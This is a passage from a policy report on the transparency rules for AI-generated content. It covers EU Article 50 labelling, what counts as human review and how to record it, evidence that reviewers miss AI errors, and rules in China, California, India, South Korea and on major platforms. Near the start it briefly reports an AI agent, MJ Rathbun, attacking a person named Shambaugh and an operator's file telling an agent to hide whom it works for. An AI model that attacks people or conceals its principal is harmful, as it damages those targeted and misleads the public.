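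Shambaugh lacked this information when MJ Rathbun attacked him, months before Article 50 applied. The duty would probably cover the same exchange in the EU today, because the Commission's examples of interactive systems include coding agents and bots on social networks.

However, the duty to name the person behind an agent has two weak points. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could decide that the Commission has added a requirement the legislators did not write. The duty also falls on the provider, so an operator who told an agent to conceal whom it worked for, perhaps in a personality file like MJ Rathbun's, would not obviously breach Article 50(1) unless the operator also counted as its provider.

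The Commission states in paragraph 94 that the marking duty, by contrast, concerns how content was made, "not … who created the content". To protect personal data, it advises providers not to process any information about the creator for marking and detection.

The two paragraphs are consistent because they cover different situations. Suppose the example site's agent emails a councillor to ask about the swimming pool. This is an interaction, so the agent should disclose that it is an AI system acting for the news company. When it later publishes the article, the marking only has to show that AI made the text. Most people would see only the article, and they would not learn from the marking who was behind it. The marking also doesn't cover how the agent worked, because the Commission excludes intermediate reasoning and web requests that people are not meant to see.

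This limits what the rules can do about covert political sites. If sites like those that posed as local news before the 2026 US elections operated in the EU, they would have to label their unreviewed AI articles, but voters could read the label and still not learn who paid for the site. Looking at European democracy more broadly, Kovalchuk (2026) similarly concludes in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the new duties can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference or internal division.

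### The 400-article site

The swimming-pool story clearly needs a label, because it informs the public about a local authority's spending and nobody reviewed it. One of the Commission's examples is very similar, an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The other council reports that the site publishes each day without review need labels too. A notice on the front page would not be enough, because the duty applies to each item and many readers arrive directly from a search engine.

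Pictures have a separate test. If the site illustrated the story with a realistic AI-generated photograph of a leaking pool roof, the picture would probably be a deep fake, even if no such pool existed. The Commission considers it enough that the subject could plausibly exist and that the picture would falsely appear authentic. An editor's approval would not remove the need for a label, because the exception for reviewed content covers only text. A cartoon of the pool would not normally need a label, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

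The Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that providers need not mark. But it also gives a reviewed AI translation as an example of text exempt from the labelling duty, which implies that an unreviewed one needs a label. If the site published an automatic French version of an article that a journalist had written in English, the page might carry a label for readers but no marking that software could detect.

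The syndication partner had no say in how the site used AI, so the Commission does not treat it as a deployer, and Article 50 does not require it to label its copy. This is a significant gap for readers, who see only the partner's name. To address it, the Commission expects the original deployer to take proportionate steps, for example through contracts with its distributors. The example site should therefore make the label a condition of syndication. If the partner used its own AI tool to rewrite the story, it would become a deployer of that tool, and the labelling duty could apply to it directly.

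The company that hosts the site's pages and the search engines and social networks that send readers to it are similarly not deployers when they only store or distribute other people's content. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve markings and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. They may still have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. A platform also becomes a provider if it offers its own image generator, or a deployer if it uses AI to make its own advertisements.

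### A hobbyist's blogging agent

The Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Suppose a hobbyist in the EU runs an agent that writes a blog about local politics, publishes posts without asking first, and replies to comments. On the Commission's reading, the hobbyist would not have to label the posts. The exemption would end if the blog earned regular advertising income or promoted the hobbyist's freelance business, because the Commission counts any activity with a regular economic benefit as professional.

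It is less certain that a public blog can be "purely personal" at all. The Commission thinks public distribution does not rule it out, since its examples of exempt use include deep fakes that individuals spread on social media. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice read similar words in data protection law more strictly, holding that publishing people's details on an open web page was not a purely personal activity. The two laws have different aims, so the court might not apply the same reasoning to the AI Act. If it did, many hobbyists would have to label their agents' posts on matters of public interest.

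The personal exemption covers only deployers, so the companies behind the hobbyist's tools still have their duties. The agent's provider would have to design it to disclose, when it replies to comments, that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. The posts would need marking, but any code the agent wrote would not, because the Commission excludes source code from the marking duty.

These rules apply to open-source software if it is a complete AI system. The Commission exempts the makers of open-source components, such as a model or a software tool that is not a system in itself. A hobbyist who combined several components into an agent might then be the only possible provider. The personal exemption would not help, because it doesn't cover providers' duties. It seems unlikely that legislators meant to hold a hobbyist to the same marking standards as OpenAI, but the guidelines do not resolve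 this case.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the example site had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated. They may count a company's adherence to the code in its favour.

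National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as the developers of the main chatbots do, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions. The example site uses another company's model, so its national authority would supervise it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to that authority, so the councillor could do so over a missing label.

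Enforcement is at an early stage. The grace period for marking by older systems ended only on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Faegre Drinker expects the strictness of early enforcement to depend on each national authority's approach, so two similar sites in different countries could be treated differently.

An authority may also find it hard to find out what went wrong with a particular article. Deployers who sign the code have to document how they handle labels, but a general description of the process with some real examples can be enough. If the swimming-pool story appeared without its label and the site had kept no event log, the site could hand over its written procedure and still be unable to explain why the label was missing.

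## What counts as human review, and can a record prove it?

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the example site could have left the label off the swimming-pool story if the article had undergone human review or editorial control and someone held editorial responsibility for it. This exception gives publishers who dislike the label a reason to claim that an editor reviewed an article, and people outside the newsroom usually can't check.

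### The legal test

The European Commission explains the exception in paragraphs 133 to 138 of its guidelines. Human review means that at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of a text. The editor's reasons must also concern the substance, such as whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy.

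Under paragraph 135, none of these counts as human review: correcting spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy, letting software do the review, or approving a text without engaging with what it says. Redazione Zero, where only AI verifiers check the facts, would probably fail this test. Coastside News, where people mostly correct the spelling of names, would fail too if it published in the EU, though it labels its AI reports anyway. The pipeline that Mediahuis is testing could pass if the editor at the end checks facts as well as wording.

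A publisher could challenge this strict reading in court, since the Act doesn't mention fact-checking. It requires only that the content "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control". A site might argue that its process as a whole is enough if editors check some articles and can stop any of them. Editors-in-chief of large newspapers don't read every article either, but they delegate the reading to other people. It is hard to see how an article that no person opened "has undergone" human review.

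Under paragraph 136, a publisher also loses the exception if an AI system makes any substantive change after the editor's approval. Suppose an editor approves the swimming-pool story and the software then replaces the headline "Committee approves €40,000 for roof repairs" with "Council to rebuild swimming pool". The new headline changes the meaning, so the site would have to label the article or have someone review it again. Correcting a comma would presumably not matter, but the Commission does not say which changes count as substantive.

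Editorial responsibility is a separate condition. Whoever holds it has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the holder can be a person, an editorial board or the publishing company. A company can accept this responsibility for 400 articles a day without reading any of them. The Commission wants the holder's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information, but it accepts the name of a function, such as "editor-in-chief". The councillor would then know whom to write to but not who, if anyone, had read the article.

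The same claim about review matters under the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that gives news outlets some protection when very large platforms want to remove or restrict their content. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an outlet seeking this protection must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The example site could comply with the AI Act by labelling its unread articles, but it could not truthfully make this declaration.

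### How the code dropped records of individual reviews

The code of practice on AI-generated content required less evidence of review with each version, from the first draft to the second to the final code. The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from December 2025, covered this evidence in Measure 5.3. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in March, moved it to Commitment 4, where it stayed in the final code.

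| What a deployer who signs must have | December 2025 | March 2026 | Final, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overview of the staff and measures for review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Minimal documentation" that the texts underwent review | Yes | Yes | No, a policy is enough |
| Date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
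| Reference to the approved version | Yes | No | No |
| Separate route for media companies | No | They may rely on existing processes | They may apply existing procedures instead |

The final code does not require signatories to document "individual instances" of review, though they may record more. Bontcheva and colleagues limit the separate route to media companies that already follow editorial standards and are subject to regulation or self-regulation.

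Even the December draft would have produced weak evidence. It required the name of the person or company responsible for publication, not the name of the reviewer. The reference to the approved version could be a file name or a web address, and either can stay the same while the text changes. Signatories did not have to record what the reviewer had checked. The example site could have written "approved 1 December" next to the address of the swimming-pool story, and the entry would have looked the same whether an editor had spent 20 minutes or five seconds reviewing the story.

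In March, the chairs explained such changes in general terms, saying they had made any element that went beyond the Act voluntary. They did not specifically mention the date and the version reference, but the reason fits, because Article 50(4) requires a review and contains nothing about records. The European Commission said the second draft made it easier for publishers to rely on existing practices.

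The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists had lobbied for a change. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), they called Measure 5.3 an "unacceptable formalisation" of editorial work. They argued that the law already regulates editorial control, and that requiring paperwork from publishers to use a journalistic exception gives governments indirect oversight of editorial decisions. In their view, the measure conflicted with the constitutional protection of the press in Sweden and Norway and with the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They proposed that authorities presume editorial control at outlets that are already legally responsible for what they publish.

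The unions were not objecting to review itself. The European Federation of Journalists wants news organisations to prohibit AI from generating content without it.

The argument for individual records is that the exception applies to individual texts, and a policy can't show that anyone followed it for a particular text. A dated entry would also deter some false claims, because an editor who approves an unread article under her own name makes a specific false statement, while a company that neglects its policy can blame a lapse. A contributor to *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, asks for a "verifiable chain" showing who stood behind the act of publishing. Honest publishers could also use the records to answer false accusations.

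The unions' concerns are strongest where a record would contain an editor's reasoning or hints about a confidential source, and where officials could demand it routinely. They are weaker for a date and a version reference, which most publishing software stores anyway. The unions also argued that editorial media need less regulation than "other actors" because they already work under strict rules. That argument supports a separate route for newspapers, but not dropping the records for everyone else, including companies that have never employed an editor, as the final code does.

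### Two editors and 400 articles

If the example site's two editors each spend one of their eight working hours on breaks and messages, they have a combined 840 minutes left, or 2.1 minutes for each of the 400 articles.

The swimming-pool story has 3,100 characters, or about 500 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, an editor needs just over two minutes to read it once. That leaves her no time to open the committee report, find the cost of the roof and compare it with the article. Even if the editors opened all 400 articles, they could at best read each one, but the Commission's test requires them to check the facts.

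Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes, which is not long for an article with several names and figures. The two editors could then review 56 articles a day.

| Approach | Articles reviewed | Minutes for each | Articles that could go without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two editors open everything | 400 | 2.1 | Probably none |
| Two editors review a random sample | 56 | 15 | 56 |
| Two editors review the riskiest articles | 56 | 15 | 56 |
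| Fifteen editors review everything | 400 | 15 | 400 |

Sampling and risk-based review can both meet the legal test, but only for the articles an editor examines. The site would have to either label the other 344 or publish only the 56 it can review. The second option would cost nothing in wages but would defeat the purpose of the pipeline.

A random sample is most useful for estimating how often the software makes mistakes. If hallucinated claims were as common on the example site as in the AI-generated newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked, 41% of its daily articles, or about 164, would contain at least one. A sample of 56 would include about 23 of these, and the editors could estimate the overall rate to within about 12 percentage points. But about 141 faulty articles would still be published without an editor reading them. The site's rate might be far lower, since it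 works from official documents and has a checking program.

Review by risk directs the editors' time to articles where an error would do most harm, such as a report that accuses a named person of fraud. But it depends on the software that ranks the articles. The swimming-pool story went out unread because the software did not classify it as sensitive, although a tenfold error in public spending is serious. The site could add another kind of warning, such as one for any figure that the checking program can't find in the source. Articles chosen by risk are not typical, so the editors could not use them to estimate the whole site's error rate.

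Combining the two methods would work better than using either alone. If the editors reviewed 46 risky articles and 10 random ones each day, they would have a random sample of 300 after a month, enough to estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. The law would still require 344 labels a day.

### How well do reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers with enough time will still miss errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to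 epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

At that level of performance, a physician had a 25% to 35% chance of handling a given error properly. If the example site hired 15 editors who did no better, and 164 articles contained one error each, between 107 and 123 would still be wrong after review. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because answering patients and checking council reports are different work. But all 400 articles could meet the Commission's definition of human review, and the site could publish the faulty ones without a label.

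The design of the task affects how carefully people check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

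These participants were online workers, not editors, and the AI was simulated. But newsroom editors often have the same incentive, because approving an article takes one click, while correcting a mistake means looking up the right figure, rewriting the sentence and perhaps explaining the delay.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but experts still accept many of them. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Another review article, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence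 of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without any advice. It adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help. On a news site, a link to the exact page of the council report would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph from the model justifying its figure.

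Some evidence is much more favourable to review. *For the record*, a review article on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician checking a note of her own consultation can remember what the patient said, whereas the site's editors did not attend the committee meeting. The article also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An editor might confirm every figure in the swimming-pool story without learning that the committee had approved the money on condition that the pool close for the summer.

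The same article reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Even at that pace, the site would need five editors to review all 400 articles, and two editors could review 186.

Research on journalists is thin. In a small case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. Many of the errors were faults of style or substance, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, rather than false statements. When asked whether "training my own railings", a phrase in one script, was a real expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it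 was a thing."

None of these studies tested editors who check AI-written news against its sources, so their error rates should not be applied to newsrooms. They still give good reason to doubt that a review has made an article accurate, even when the reviewer is competent and honest.

### Proving that an editor reviewed one article

Suppose the site had published the swimming-pool story without a label, with the wrong figure of €400,000, and the company told the councillor that an editor had reviewed it. If the company had signed the code and done only what Commitment 4 requires, it could produce a policy, a staff overview and the name of whoever was responsible, but none of these would mention the article. The staff overview might even count against the company, because an inspector could do the same arithmetic and ask how two people had reviewed 400 articles.

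An authority also couldn't infer from the wrong figure that nobody reviewed the content, because reviewers often miss errors.

Some software offers better evidence. Labrador CMS, a publishing software vendor, says it logs journalists' edits to AI drafts in the background, and markets the log as support for the exception. Such a log can help, but edits are a poor measure of review, because an editor can check every fact in a correct article without changing anything, or fix a comma without checking the facts.

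The most convincing evidence would come from outside the publisher. If the editor had emailed the committee's clerk at 08:40 to confirm the cost, the clerk would have a copy that the publisher could not alter. Few articles will have such evidence, so the publisher needs its own record, made at the time of the review. Here is a minimal record for an invented case in which an editor reads the story before publication and catches the error.

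| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Local government editor, individual account | Identifies who can answer questions |
| Time | Opened 08:31, decided 08:46 | Places the review before publication and allows a check on workload |
| Version hashes | Draft read: `b2e4…`; text approved: `77c0…` | Ties the decision to exact texts |
| Checks | Cost compared with page 3 of the committee report; names compared with the minutes; cost confirmed with the clerk | Shows what the editor says she verified |
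| Changes | €400,000 corrected to €40,000 | Shows the effect of the review |
| Decision | Approved | Separates approval from rejection or a request for more work |

This record contains much more than the value `human_validated` in a C2PA manifest. An editor can still complete it quickly, because the software can fill in every field except the checks and the decision. She should describe the checks in her own words, since a row of boxes makes it easy to tick them all. The form should also require as much work to approve an article as to reject it. If approval took less work, the site would recreate the condition in which participants in the study by Beck and colleagues let more errors through.

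The approved hash would help the site comply with paragraph 136. Just before publication, the software would hash the headline and text again. If the result differed from `77c0…`, the software would hold the article until an editor looked at the change or the site added a label. A hash doesn't show whether a change is substantive, so a person would have to look at even a moved comma.

*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that tracking provenance in fact-checking systems is not feasible when people and models edit a text repeatedly. That is a serious objection to any record that tries to attribute each sentence to a human or a machine. But a review record only has to identify the exact version the editor approved, regardless of how many people and models edited it beforehand.

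To meet the unions' concern about oversight, the publisher could keep these records itself and have an outside service timestamp only their hashes each day. If someone disputed the swimming-pool story, the publisher could disclose its record and timestamp without revealing the records of other articles. Editors could also leave the names of confidential sources out of the field for checks.

Records like these are better at exposing a false claim of review than at proving a true one. If one account approved 200 articles in a morning, or approved a 500-word story four seconds after opening it, that is strong evidence that nobody examined the articles. Fifteen minutes between opening and approval proves little, because the editor may have been reading the committee report or away from the desk. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with AI agents, concludes that the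 amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight. Participants described staying active in a long exchange without thinking about its content, and some noticed only later that their attention had slipped. The study found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight.

An editor can also write "compared with page 3" in the field for checks without opening the report. The site could log whether she opened the file, but not whether she read the right line. Her job title does not show that she understands municipal budgets. Naming a reviewer also makes it easy to blame her for errors caused by a workload that the company set.

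The site could learn more about the quality of its reviews by testing them, as Biro and colleagues did. It might plant 20 errors a month in drafts, count how many the editors catch, and remove the rest before publication. The company's claims about review would be more believable if editors caught 18, but if they caught only six, the company would know that they needed more time or better access to the sources, whatever the review records showed.

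## What do other governments and the platforms require?

The EU code of practice leaves most of a record's contents to the companies that make AI systems, but China and California each list facts that must accompany AI-generated files. India and South Korea rely more on labels. The four jurisdictions outside the EU all had rules in force in December 2026, though some of California's duties start later.

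### China's seven fields

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes, according to the translation of *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Companies that offer generative tools to the public must put a hidden label in each file's metadata. If the output could mislead people, as text from a writing tool might, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. In audio, this can be the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

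A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, fixes the format of the hidden label. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full. Under this standard, an AI-generated picture of the swimming pool might carry the following invented record:

```json
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "Example Image Company",
  "ProduceID": "pool-0412",
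  "ReservedCode1": "",
  "ContentPropagator": "Example Social Network",
  "PropagateID": "post-88315",
  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

The value 1 means that AI generated the picture, 2 that it may have, and 3 that someone suspects it did. The next two fields identify the company that offers the generative tool and the number that company gave the picture. The platform that distributes the picture, called the propagator, adds its own number. Either company can optionally use its reserved field for security data such as a digital signature. The standard has no field for the model's version, the time, the prompt or a reviewer.

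The record also doesn't name the news site. The standard defines the producer as whoever provides the generation service to the public, including through a programming interface. The example site publishes articles but doesn't offer a generation service, so the producer field would name the company whose image model it used. An investigator would have to ask that company which customer had generated picture `pool-0412`.

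Whether the company could answer depends on its logs, and the measures set a retention period in only one situation. If a customer asks for output without the visible label, the company may supply it after explaining the customer's labelling duties, but must then keep "relevant logs" for at least six months. Automated news sites have an obvious reason to ask for unlabelled text, so this rule could affect many pipelines. But the measures don't define which logs are relevant, and a councillor who complained after seven months might find that the company had deleted them. An older Chinese regulation on synthetic media also requires providers to keep logs, according to Conventus Law.

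People who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform then has to choose one of three notices:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the notice states that AI generated the content.
- If there is no hidden label but the user has declared AI use, the notice states that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, the notice states that it suspects AI generation.

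This system records the strength of the evidence, which a plain "AI" label does not. However, the third notice depends on the platform looking for signs of AI, and an official of China's internet regulator says detection is not mandatory, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

The official also explained that the hidden label keeps only the most recent platform. If the pool picture moved from one social network to another, the second network's name would replace the first, whereas a C2PA manifest can link back to earlier versions. The hidden label also sits in a file's header, and bare text has no header. The standard's examples of hidden labels are an image, an audio file and a video. Readers of the swimming-pool story itself would depend mostly on the visible label and the publisher's declaration.

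Chinese authorities have enforced the rules on a large scale. TechNode (2026) reports a campaign that penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The violations also included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures, so it is unclear from these totals how many people had only left off a label. China Daily reported that regulators later, in April 2026, also penalised the video editor CapCut and two other AI products over labelling, summoning the operators and punishing responsible staff.

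### California's fuller record, for everything except text

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set by *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (AGORA, 2025). On 30 September, an amendment, SB 1000, rewrote the Act's main duties with immediate effect. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, has the new text in its legislative database.

Under SB 1000, the provider of a generative AI system must include a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio recording the system creates or alters, as far as technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and similar minor changes don't count as alterations. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider can put the information in the file or link to a permanent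 web page, and must use a format that works with widely recognised standards. A C2PA manifest could hold all of this information.

This is the most detailed record that any of the four governments requires. California requires the system's version, while the EU code makes stating the model's version optional. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* reports that the chairs of the working group that drafted the EU's marking rules call those rules "aligned" with California's. Both do combine hidden marks with a free tool for checking them, but only the EU's rules cover text, so California would require a disclosure for the invented photograph of a leaking roof but not for the swimming-pool story.

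SB 1000 extended these duties to many more companies. The Act originally applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it now covers anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California. The example site doesn't let the public use its software, so it would probably not be a covered provider, but the company that sold it an image model would be.

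A company that learns a licensee has disabled its system's disclosures has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. But the company has no duty to check what its licensees do, so it might not find out that one has disabled the disclosures. The penalty for each violation is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million over a year. Only the state's attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue, so a person harmed by a fake picture could not sue under the Act.

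The record does not identify a person. The free checking tool is not allowed to reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. This protects both someone who uses an image generator to mock a politician and the anonymous owner of a covert news site.

Unlike China and the EU, California no longer asks providers for a visible label. SB 1000 deleted the requirement, in the superseded text on Public.Law, that they offer users the option of one. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). That worry is reasonable while many systems leave no marks. But large platforms will soon have to show users which content carries a record of AI generation,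 so people may still assume that everything else is authentic.

The platform duties start on 1 January 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). They apply to social networks, search engines, and file-sharing and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for provenance data, show whether it identifies AI-generated content, and let users inspect it. Many platforms have stripped this data in the past, but they must not knowingly do so under the new duties where keeping it is technically feasible. They do not have to display personal information or process records in formats that no established standards body has issued.

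Also from January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply a system that leaves out the disclosures. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have similar duties for devices they first produce for sale from 2028, so that real recordings can carry a record too.

### India and South Korea

India's rules on synthetic content came into force on 20 February 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. They apply to intermediaries, which include social networks and companies that offer tools for making content online. Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* reports that an intermediary whose tool creates synthetic content must ensure the content has a prominent label and, where technically possible, permanent metadata or an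 identifier that helps trace its origin. Large social networks must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers and apply the label, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

India is the only one of the four to require platforms to verify what users declare. A platform can look for a hidden identifier, but if it finds none it must rely on a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Platforms also have little time to judge difficult cases. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of notification, down from 36.

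The minister listed synthetic text among the threats, but the rules do not cover it. They apply only to "audio, visual or audio-visual information" that appears to be real, according to the definition quoted by another law firm, Fox Mandal. The example site could therefore publish all 400 articles in India without a label.

In November 2026, the Indian government separately sent news sites and streaming services an advisory covering nine areas, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). The advisory asks them to time-stamp visuals and take more care with AI-generated content. A time-stamp would help viewers recognise old footage, but it would not show how the visuals were made.

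South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they are using it and to label the output as AI-generated. The notice must be clear for sound, images and video that people could easily mistake for reality. Text counts as output under the Act, but the duties fall on companies that provide AI products and services, not on customers who use them to make content. A Korean version of the example site would probably count as a customer. The company behind its language model would have to label the text it delivered, and the site could then publish the article without the label.

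The Korean Act does not specify what a record must contain, so a company can comply without stating a model's version or giving an item a number. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

### Can an American state require labels on news?

The Californian Act applies to toolmakers, while the NY FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in February 2026, would apply to news organisations. As introduced, the bill would require them to label news that generative AI had substantially produced and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. This is stricter than the EU's approach, in which proper review removes the need for a label on text. Under the New York bill, the example site could not publish its unread articles, even if it labelled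 them.

Such a law would face an objection under the US First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to publish. In *Riley* (1988), it held that forcing people to state facts, like forcing them to state opinions, can burden speech. A publisher could argue that a compulsory AI label suggests its work is unreliable, and that a compulsory review gives the state part of the editor's job.

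Supporters of disclosure can reply with *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising to prevent deception. They can argue that a label such as "AI wrote this article" states a fact about how the article was produced and leaves the publisher free to print whatever it likes. But *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and courts protect news much more strongly. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, a California law aimed at speakers who publish deceptive election content, and criticised a rule that would have required very large labels on parodies.

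The Californian Act is probably easier to defend, because it makes a company describe its own product in metadata and imposes no duty on the person who publishes the result. A law requiring the name of whoever initiated an item would be harder to defend. In *McIntyre* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to distribute anonymous political leaflets, and the owner of a political blogging agent could rely on the same principle. The New York bill's review requirement is the most doubtful, since it would ban some lawful and accurate articles because of how their publisher made them.

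### What platforms ask of uploaders

The large video and social platforms require much less of uploaders than California requires of toolmakers. Each platform requires a yes-or-no answer about the item. Platforms can change their rules without legislation, so the dates of those rules matter.

Since March 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic content that they made or significantly altered with AI or other tools. This includes making a real person appear to say something they did not, changing footage of a real event, and showing a realistic scene that never happened. Uploaders don't have to disclose using AI to write a script. If the example site turned the swimming-pool story into a video, it would have to disclose an AI-generated scene of water pouring through the roof, but not an AI-written script that gave the wrong cost over real footage. YouTube can add a label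 itself, and it may remove videos or stop sharing advertising income if an uploader repeatedly fails to disclose.

TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and since May 2024 it has also added labels automatically when it finds C2PA metadata. It can remove or restrict content that breaks its rules. Meta's 2024 policy for Facebook and Instagram requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, with unspecified penalties for those who do not. For images, Meta relies more on signals in the file. None of these rules covers an ordinary text post, so MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would not have needed a label on any of these platforms.

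Software can make the declaration too. The programming interfaces of YouTube and TikTok each have a field that marks an upload as AI-generated (`containsSyntheticMedia` and `is_aigc`, respectively). A pipeline can set the field to true or false for every video without anyone checking the video. Both platforms keep uploads from newly registered software private until the developer passes an audit. In its developer guidelines, TikTok also expects the account holder to see and agree to each post. This would rule out a fully autonomous pipeline if TikTok could tell whether the agreement came from a person.

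Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through its Kindle store to tell it whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited the material heavily afterwards. They need not disclose AI assistance, such as help with editing text they wrote themselves. The disclosure goes to Amazon, not to readers. Amazon can reject or remove books that break its guidelines and, in serious cases, close the publisher's account.

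In June 2025 the music service Deezer began using its own detector to tag albums containing fully AI-generated tracks, and it leaves those tracks out of its recommendations. An operator therefore can't avoid the tag by lying about how a track was made, but a musician whose recording the detector wrongly flags has to prove that AI didn't generate it.

Google Search's March 2024 policy on "scaled content abuse" prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings when they offer readers little value. It applies whether people, AI or both wrote the pages. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. Publishing 400 articles a day would not by itself put the example site in violation, because residents may find its council reports useful. Labeling articles as AI-written does not affect whether a site complies.

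### Which parts of the record each regime covers

The table shows what each regime requires in a record or declaration about an AI-generated item. "Account" means that the platform knows which account uploaded the item, but this may not identify a person.

| Regime | Provider | Model version | Time | Content identifier | Initiator | Instructions | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Encouraged | Allowed | Signing time, where available | Not specified | No | No | No |
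| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| California (not text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| India (not text) | Through the identifier | No | No | Where feasible | No | No | No |
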